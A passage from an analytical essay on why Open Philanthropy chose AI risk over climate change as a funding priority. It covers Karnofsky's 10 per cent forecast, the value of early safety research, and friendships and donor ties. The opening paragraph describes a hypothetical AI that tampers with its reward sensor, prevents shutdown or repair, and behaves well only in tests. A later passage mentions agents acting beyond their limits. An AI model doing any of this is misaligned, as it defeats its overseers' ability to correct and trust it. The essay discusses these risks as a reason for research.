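He described one of them in detail. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari video games by trying to get the highest score. Inside a game, the only way to get a high score is to play well. A more capable system that acted in the real world might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its score, set it to the maximum, and then stop anyone from switching it off or repairing it. This would solve the problem its designers set, but not in the way they wanted. The system might also behave perfectly in tests, because it would need a lot of experience of the world before it could discover that tampering was possible.

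Researchers could already work on designing AI systems that pursue a real goal instead of a signal they can fake, without waiting for a system capable of faking one. Karnofsky also mentioned teaching systems what people value, making their decisions easier to understand, and getting them to notice when conditions differ from those in their training.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei, Steinhardt and four other researchers, appeared in June 2016. It describes five problems of this kind, mostly using the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean the floor faster. The paper came out too late to influence the decision, but Karnofsky added a link to it in his May post. It made the field easier to enter, since a graduate student could work on one of its problems without having an opinion about superintelligence.

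These problems made the cause workable in the limited sense that people could do relevant research and tell whether they were making progress. This doesn't show that solving the problems would prevent a catastrophe. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had said only that it was "intuitively plausible" that progress on such research would reduce the risk.

### The 10 per cent forecast

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. Without this forecast, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority.

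To make the forecast easier to check, Karnofsky described three developments that would probably count as transformative AI:

- AI systems become able to do everything human scientists would do to develop a new technology, without help, and that technology drives a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- AI systems become able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at a similar cost.
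- AI-based surveillance, weapons or something similar drives a change of that size directly.

He drew on three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it suggested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A survey of leading AI researchers | A 10 per cent chance by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean) of AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person | Respondents probably answered off the cuff |
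| Trends in computing power | Affordable computers might match the brain's processing power within 20 years, or might already have done so | Processing power says little about what AI can do |
| A list of open problems in AI | A 10 per cent chance or more of transformative AI within 20 years | A small, unrepresentative group drew it up and had not published it |

The survey came from a 2014 paper by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky thought the respondents might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their predicted dates too early. But they might also have overlooked how quickly money and researchers were entering the field, which would make the dates too late. Some prominent researchers disagreed with them completely. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky could not find a systematic argument for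 that view.

Karnofsky relied most on the list of open problems. Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another AI researcher, had spent months listing the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not, and then worked on the list with three other early-career researchers. The list did not seem especially long. Many of the problems looked as if they might share solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

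He acknowledged the forecast's weaknesses. He wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood, and that trying might be entirely futile. The three advisers were his friends and still junior. The group might have missed many problems, and one it did list, learning from unlabelled data, could prove very hard. He did not expect to convince readers, because they could not check the list or the many private conversations behind the forecast. He also worried about an "echo chamber" in which his advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his views.

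AI researchers made overconfident forecasts before the mid-1970s that proved badly wrong. Karnofsky thought that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them had it existed then, but he saw little sign of similar overconfidence since.

Another weakness is that Karnofsky held the survey's respondents to a standard he could not publicly meet himself. He distrusted their answers because they had not broken the question into parts. His advisers had done so, but he published neither the parts nor their probabilities. Outsiders could therefore treat the 10 per cent estimate only as the judgement of about half a dozen people he trusted.

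History provides a rough check. To anyone who thought transformative AI was too extreme to expect, Karnofsky replied that the agricultural and industrial revolutions had both happened in the last 10,000 years, the second of them in the last 300. Depending on the period, this gives very different odds for any given 20 years:

- Two revolutions in 10,000 years: 2 ÷ 10,000 × 20 = 0.4 per cent
- One revolution in 300 years: 1 ÷ 300 × 20 ≈ 6.7 per cent

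The 10 per cent forecast is far above the first figure but only slightly above the second. The recent period is probably the better guide, because the industrial revolution sped up invention. But these odds are for a revolution of any kind, so the forecast still needed good evidence that AI in particular was a strong candidate.

### The comparison with worst-case climate change

Besides worst-case climate change, the upheavals that Karnofsky compared with transformative AI included pandemics, far greater control over the human body and brain, extremely cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing. He thought few of them were much more likely within about 20 years, and he gave three reasons why AI stood out:

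1. The field was moving quickly and had produced striking results.
2. There was a believable route from those results to transformative AI, through a fairly small number of further breakthroughs.
3. Nobody could name a concrete obstacle that clearly blocked this route.

He admitted he had not investigated many of the alternatives to his satisfaction. Open Philanthropy had reviewed extreme warming in 2013, but he gave no probability for it here, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was.

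The 20-year limit puts climate change at a disadvantage, because worst-case warming would arrive late this century or after it, however much people emit in the meantime. But emissions over those 20 years affect whether it arrives at all. Karnofsky chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, which makes a danger 20 years away urgent for a funder. The same reasoning supports acting early on climate change. A fairer test would compare how much a grant made now could change the chance of each disaster, whenever it might happen.

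His third reason is also weaker than it sounds. He contrasted AI with growing meat from stem cells, where people could already point to slow experiments and regulatory hurdles. But people can usually list the obstacles in a field they understand well, so a short list in a younger field may only mean that nobody has reached the hard problems yet.

The first two reasons are stronger. In 2016 AI was advancing much faster than most observers had expected a decade earlier, while nothing had recently made catastrophic warming look more likely. These are good reasons to expect AI to change the world sooner than the other candidates, but they don't show whether the change would be harmful or whether a donor could do anything about it. Open Philanthropy partly addressed this by arguing that nothing else as likely had such a wide range between its best and worst outcomes.

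### Whether it was too early to start

Karnofsky also used the forecast for half of his answer to the futility objection. He argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, its designers would be more likely to use methods that existed in 2016, and early research would be more likely to help them.

With invented numbers, suppose research done in 2016 has a 30 per cent chance of being relevant if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and only a 2 per cent chance if it arrives later:

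(0.1 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.03 + 0.018 = 4.8 per cent

The early scenario has a tenth of the probability but accounts for more than 60 per cent of the chance that the research matters. If the forecast for the early scenario is 1 per cent instead, the total chance that the research matters falls to about 2.3 per cent, and most of it comes from the later scenario. The higher forecast therefore roughly doubles the value of the research in this example, which is a substantial difference but not the whole case for the research.

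The rest of his answer did not depend on dates. He argued that even if the research came to nothing, funding it would train people who might do better work later. Open Philanthropy was already supporting slow, uncertain work on immigration and macroeconomic policy for similar reasons. This defence is reasonable but limited, because a funder could say the same about almost any young field. It favours AI only if the cause's importance and neglectedness already make it attractive. Karnofsky used it this way, writing that a "reasonable amount of potential" was sufficient given the other two criteria.

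He also accepted that catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent. In that case, early work would look like a waste in hindsight.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

Karnofsky's 20-year period ends in May 2036. As of October 2026, AI had not transformed the world by his definition. People still set the direction of scientific research, and the tasks that made up most jobs in 2016 include much farming, building and other physical work that AI systems cannot take over.

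But today's AI systems can do far more than those of 2016. They write software, help to prove new mathematical results and carry out parts of AI research under human supervision. A forecaster who had spread the 10 per cent evenly over the 20 years, and had learned nothing since, would now put the chance of transformative AI in the second 10 years at about 5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Progress since 2016 is a good reason to put the chance well above that.

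A single outcome can't show that 10 per cent was the right number. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, Karnofsky will have given that outcome ten times the probability that someone who said 1 per cent did. If it doesn't, the person who said 1 per cent will have given the actual outcome only 1.1 times the probability he did (0.99 ÷ 0.9). Karnofsky's forecast now looks more sensible than the view that such systems were hundreds of years away, and it may have been too cautious.

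His account of how progress would happen has held up well so far. Deep learning still underlies the leading systems, and one general approach has spread to a very wide range of tasks. This also weakens the futility objection, because the methods are similar enough that the problems of 2016 still apply. AI companies have reported agents that acted well outside the limits set for them. These incidents fall far short of a global catastrophe, but they show that unwanted behaviour by capable agents is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

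### Whether the early grants reduced the risk

Even if Karnofsky was right about AI, he could have funded the wrong things. The best early evidence on whether he did is Open Philanthropy's review of its 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, written about a year and a half after the projects began.

About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Good Ventures added its money. Six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The institute reported that the whole programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that the researchers had organised or attended 87 workshops. But the programme would have gone ahead anyway, so Open Philanthropy thought its money had "probably relatively small" effects on these wider benefits. Lempel believed taking part had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth all the time he spent on it.

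The staff had also become more concerned that some researchers were calling their work AI safety when they would have done it anyway. If this was common, fewer people were ready to work on the problem than the large number of applications in 2015 had suggested.

Papers and workshops are signs of a growing field, which was the grant's main purpose, but they aren't evidence that the research made a catastrophe less likely. The review did not assess this, and it came too early to do so. The incidents reported by 2026 aren't enough to judge it either, since nobody knows how many there would have been without the grants.

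Some grants could have increased the risk. The staff discussed this in 2015 with Paul Christiano, a doctoral student who worked on AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he thought that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for it, but he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. He thought a funder who cared about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its grants sped up AI, because the funder might push other researchers towards safety.

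Open Philanthropy's later $30 million grant to OpenAI depended heavily on that judgement. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the interviewer asked Karnofsky whether he regretted the grant. OpenAI had become a leading developer of the technology that Open Philanthropy was worried about. The grant may have been among the most useful of the early grants if it made OpenAI more careful, but it may have made the problem worse if it mainly helped OpenAI move faster.

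## Networks, donors and other social explanations

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), which announced the $30 million grant, discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Ties like these suggest another kind of explanation for the choice of AI over climate change. Karnofsky and his colleagues may have believed every reason they published and still have chosen AI because of the people they knew, the industry their money came from or the kind of argument they enjoyed.

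### Reasons and causes

The reason someone gives to justify a decision is often, but not always, what caused it. If a manager hires her cousin because he is the best applicant, his ability both justifies and explains the decision. But if she would have hired him whoever else had applied, his ability may justify the decision without explaining it.

Finding a social cause therefore doesn't refute a reason, since the cousin may really be the best applicant. The two can also work together. If a friend in AI research explained an argument that Karnofsky would never have heard out from a stranger, both the friendship and the argument would have helped change his mind.

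Timing can help tell these explanations apart, because a cause has to come before its effect, and something that stayed the same for years can't by itself explain a change of mind. Social ties explain less if people with the same friends and employer disagreed, or if people without those ties reached the same view. The best evidence would show what the staff would have done if the case for funding AI risk work had looked weaker. That can't be observed directly, but cases where the published criteria conflicted with the staff's sympathies, if there were any, could provide indirect evidence.

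Karnofsky wrote much of the record for the public. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, so his awkward admissions are better evidence of what changed his mind than his justifications are.

### Friends as advisers

The evidence is stronger for personal ties than for any other social explanation. In May 2016 Karnofsky described Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism". He drew on their judgement for his 20-year forecast, and AI would have ranked lower without that forecast.

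Amodei also played a part in the first AI grant. According to Open Philanthropy, he joined the panel that reviewed research proposals for the Future of Life Institute in 2015. So the same friend helped persuade Karnofsky both that transformative AI might come soon and that useful work remained to be funded after Musk's donation.

Several friends who agree are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher has a 70 per cent chance of believing that transformative AI could come soon if it really could, and a 30 per cent chance of believing it if it couldn't. Each independent opinion multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Six researchers drew up the list of open problems that Karnofsky relied on:

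- Six independent opinions: (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁶ ≈ 161
- Six people repeating one opinion: 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3

The six worked on the list together, and Karnofsky knew three of them through shared social circles.

Karnofsky knew about the problem, which he called an "echo chamber", and explained why he accepted the risk in Open Philanthropy's April 2016 post on hits-based giving. If a few outstanding projects do most of the good, a funder that ignores the people who best understand its aims could miss one of those projects. He wrote that asking his friends to stand aside would exclude "some of the people whose opinions I value most". He admitted that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

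This is a fair argument against excluding friends, but any funder could make it, whoever their friends are. A foundation whose director lived with climate scientists could use it to defend a long list of climate grants. The argument doesn't help us decide which director has the better-informed friends.

The post also listed precautions for staff: tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best counterarguments, try to understand the main issues themselves, ask how their relationships might be distorting their view, and consult colleagues without such ties. Open Philanthropy did look for critics, and spoke to 25 AI researchers outside its circle. But it held those conversations in the couple of months before it published its case for AI, to get comments on plans it had already made. This was a useful check for serious mistakes, but a weaker one than asking the same researchers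 before choosing.

Open Philanthropy also cited its contacts as a reason for choosing AI. In May 2016 it wrote that a funder could easily do harm in this field, for instance by encouraging alarming press coverage or annoying the researchers whose help it needed. It thought a well-connected funder would be better at avoiding this, and its staff could usually reach the leading researchers they wanted to meet through at most a couple of introductions.

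If that is right, the ties gave this funder a good reason to choose AI, even if another funder should have chosen something else. But the advantage reinforces itself, because a funder with friends in AI becomes better at funding AI and doesn't find out how good it could have become at climate policy.

### The OpenAI grant and the disclosure rules

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy then proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. It expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

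The page lists the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier. It also names OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations that best fitted what Open Philanthropy was looking for. Open Philanthropy based this judgement largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy's judgement turned out well in one respect, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI developers. Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI at first about how widely to distribute powerful AI, which suggests that friendship was not the only reason for the grant. A funder with no friends at OpenAI could have made the same grant, but it could more easily have convinced outsiders that it had judged the case on its merits. Disclosing a relationship to decision-makers is also a weak precaution when the person with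 the relationship runs the organisation.

After this grant, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing such ties publicly and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Staff still had to report relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest rules ask staff to declare family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and its legal team then lists the conflicts that require action. These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't check how well they work.

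The OpenAI grant came ten months after Open Philanthropy announced its AI priority, so the grant can't explain why the organization chose AI. The grant is still evidence about Karnofsky's social circle, which he also described in his 2016 posts.

The timing is even worse for explanations based on Anthropic, which did not exist until 2021, so nobody in 2016 could have been protecting an investment in it. Dario and Daniela Amodei helped found the company after leaving OpenAI, and Moskovitz was an early investor. This is a good reason to examine the funder's more recent decisions about AI closely.

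### Money from the technology industry

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Musk all made their fortunes in technology. A donor who has watched software spread across the world in a few years may find it easy to believe that AI will change everything. Such a donor may also prefer a problem that engineers can work on to one whose main remedies are taxes and regulation.

In their book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the history of the donors and organisations that work on extreme risks from AI. They attribute the sector's rise partly to its unusual culture and its closeness to major donors. Their account relies on published material, and they call for interviews and archival work to test it.

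One striking example of these social ties predates Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and its main donor at the time was the technology investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, which was trying to build advanced AI, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

Campos and Schiff compare the situation to environmental activists and oil executives being close friends. They think the friendships have helped the field win the support of AI companies, but may also discourage funders from paying for work those companies would find hostile.

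Open Philanthropy's own writing offers some support for this. In its May 2016 case for AI, it said that regulating AI at that time would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive". Somebody with friends in the industry might well say that, but so might anyone who thought, as Karnofsky did, that the systems of 2016 were doing a lot of good and posed few risks. In the same post, Open Philanthropy proposed funding independent analysis of whether and when governments should step in, which a funder anxious to protect the industry would have had less reason to suggest.

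The larger difficulty is that technology fortunes also paid for climate work. The Hewlett Foundation, a major climate funder, got its money from a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, and Bill Gates had a fund for solar geoengineering research. Moskovitz's money had been available since 2011, four years before Good Ventures made its first large AI grant. Technology money may have helped AI risk get attention, but it doesn't predict that a donor will choose AI over climate change.

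The industry probably mattered more through the people funders met there. Karnofsky began to change his mind after he moved to San Francisco in 2013. If he had moved to a city with many energy researchers instead, he might have revised his views about climate policy.

### A taste for abstract argument

In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein describes effective altruists who start by wanting to do good and, through thought experiments about the value of future lives, end up "obsessed with much more speculative threats". He places Open Philanthropy on the thought-experiment side of the movement.

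Campos and Schiff trace this habit to the "rationalists", a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the LessWrong forum. Its members value explicit, preferably numerical reasoning and try to accept unwelcome conclusions. This would make it easier for them than for most people to take AI risk seriously before there was much evidence for it.

Karnofsky shared some of these tastes. In the long account of how he changed his mind, published through Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had found the community's style natural and appealing since he first met its members in 2007. He liked that they spelled out their reasons and preferred intense discussion to politeness. But he rejected their favourite cause for years. In a September 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, he recalled that he used to see AI risk as "a strange preoccupation" of the effective altruism community. Because he had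 these tastes all along, they can't explain why he changed his mind when he did.

Karnofsky wrote that as he became more positive about the effective altruism movement, he became "more inclined to believe" that its arguments were carefully thought through. By September 2016, he considered effective altruism the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group", and he planned to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant people in it.

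This is the clearest admission of a social cause in the record. His reasoning may still have been sound, since it makes sense to listen more closely to people who have been right before. But his opinion of the movement had risen partly because it seemed to have been right early about AI risk, and he believed its claims about AI partly because of that higher opinion. Each belief can then strengthen the other without any new evidence about AI.

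He did have other evidence on both sides. The reaction to *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference bore directly on AI risk, and he thought the movement's other favourite causes also did well by Open Philanthropy's criteria. The second point is not fully independent evidence, because the movement and Open Philanthropy used much the same criteria.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a similar loop on a larger scale in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined how the AI safety community recruits people and develops its ideas through online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might learn about the risk on a forum, get careers advice from people who already believe in it, and then do research that the next newcomer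 reads.

Their study covers a field that had already received large grants for years, so it is better evidence about how concern over AI spread and lasted than about how Open Philanthropy first came to share it.

### A problem that suited the movement

People are drawn to problems they think they can help solve. Effective altruism attracted many philosophers, mathematicians and programmers, who could imagine themselves working on how to give an AI system the right goals. Passing a carbon tax takes different skills, such as winning over voters and trade unions.

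Campos and Schiff provide some support for this. They write that people worried about AI treated it early on as a technical problem for researchers, while campaigners presented climate change and animal welfare mainly as social problems. This left little for the general public to do about AI. They also quote the scholar Garrett Broad, who found that effective altruists tend to "valorize corporate-driven tech solutions".

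Open Philanthropy's choices fit this explanation poorly. In the same period, it prioritised farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, and progress on both depends heavily on campaigning. Most of the early grants for its favourite climate cause paid for work on governance, although the cause itself looks like a technical fix.

The movement's members weren't especially well equipped to work on AI either. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not have joined the 2015 grant programme if its own non-technical staff had been expected to choose the projects.

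Ambition may well have attracted people to AI safety. So few people worked on it that a clever newcomer could become well known within a year or two, while a newcomer to climate policy would have had many established experts ahead of them. But the argument from neglectedness also favors fields where one more person makes a difference, so ambition and that argument would have led people to the same choice.

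### Whether AI risk drew money from present harms

Some critics think the focus on AI risk took money and attention from people AI was already hurting. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the dispute between researchers who study current harms, such as biased hiring software, and those who worry about losing control of advanced AI. They present the two camps as stereotypes and argue that most people's views are more mixed.

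Two of the best-known critics are Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over her paper on the problems of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (which hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that this family of ideas has roots in eugenics and leads its followers to believe that superhuman AI will determine humanity's future.

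Other critics point to the social position of the people involved. They argue that a rich and highly educated man is unlikely to suffer from a biased policing algorithm, so he may notice only the dangers that threaten everybody. Bristow and colleagues also report the charge that talk of extinction has "hijacked" the debate, distracted regulators and funders, and steered students towards the companies responsible for present harms.

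People who worry about AI risk answer that the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. They say the acronym lumps together groups with different beliefs, and that trying to prevent a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe. They also dispute that the other side is short of resources, or that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps support many of the same rules for AI companies. Campos and Schiff note that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include long sections on the ethical implications of AI, so concern about extinction had evidently not displaced ethical concerns.

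The argument about privilege does not fit Open Philanthropy's other grants. The same donors paid for malaria nets, prison reform and better treatment of chickens, which do little for wealthy Californians, and people who noticed only threats to themselves would not have chosen those causes. The argument still has some appeal because it would also explain why the donors gave climate change less priority. Wealthy Californians can protect themselves from much of the harm that warming does to poor farmers.

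At first, Open Philanthropy's AI programme probably took very little money that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. The next causes on Open Philanthropy's list in 2015 were biosecurity and solar geoengineering, not algorithmic bias. It had considered some nearer-term problems, including job losses, but expected them to develop gradually and do less extreme damage. It saw work on surveillance and drones mainly as a way into the study of larger risks.

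The charge is more plausible for attention, and for later years. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to reduce AI risk, according to Campos and Schiff, enough to train researchers and support a network of organisations. That March, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems drew more than 30,000 signatures and extensive press coverage. Legislators and journalists have limited time, and some of what they gave to the letter might otherwise have gone to harms that AI was already causing. But what the movement's concern led to in 2023 does little to explain why a handful of people chose AI over climate change in 2016.

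### The awkward facts

Most of the social explanations don't easily account for when Karnofsky changed his mind. He was sceptical of work on AI risk until about 2014, although he had known people who promoted it since 2007, and most of the suspected causes were already in place by then. The exception is his circle of friends in AI research, which grew after he moved to San Francisco. But *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and the advances in deep learning came in the same few years, so timing alone can't separate his friends' influence from that of these events.

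Berger had the same employer and donors as Karnofsky and access to much of the same research, but in June 2014 he was far less convinced about AI. The organisation's social position evidently left room for disagreement. The difference might reflect Karnofsky's friendships, or simply the seven years he had already spent thinking about the argument.

The best evidence that the stated reasons had some influence on the choice comes from early 2015. By then Karnofsky was convinced that the risk was real, and several of his friends worked on AI. Yet that March the staff ranked biosecurity first and held AI back until they knew whether Musk's donation had left anything to fund. Amodei helped them find out, which weakens this evidence somewhat, but for several months the staff followed their criteria even though their friendships gave them a reason to favor AI.

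Solar geoengineering fits the official account less well. In September 2015 the staff dropped it from their top priorities without giving a reason, although it was still neglected. They kept it on the list and continued to fund it, so they had no general aversion to climate causes.

Networks may account for part of that decision. Each cause needed somebody to work on it, and for AI, Open Philanthropy's staff found Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. They also had friends who could advise him. Geoengineering depended mainly on Lempel, who covered several other causes too. A lack of contacts did not rule a cause out, since the staff were willing to search outside their circle for a biosecurity specialist. But pursuing a cause without contacts took longer and used more staff time, when Open Philanthropy had more money than staff.
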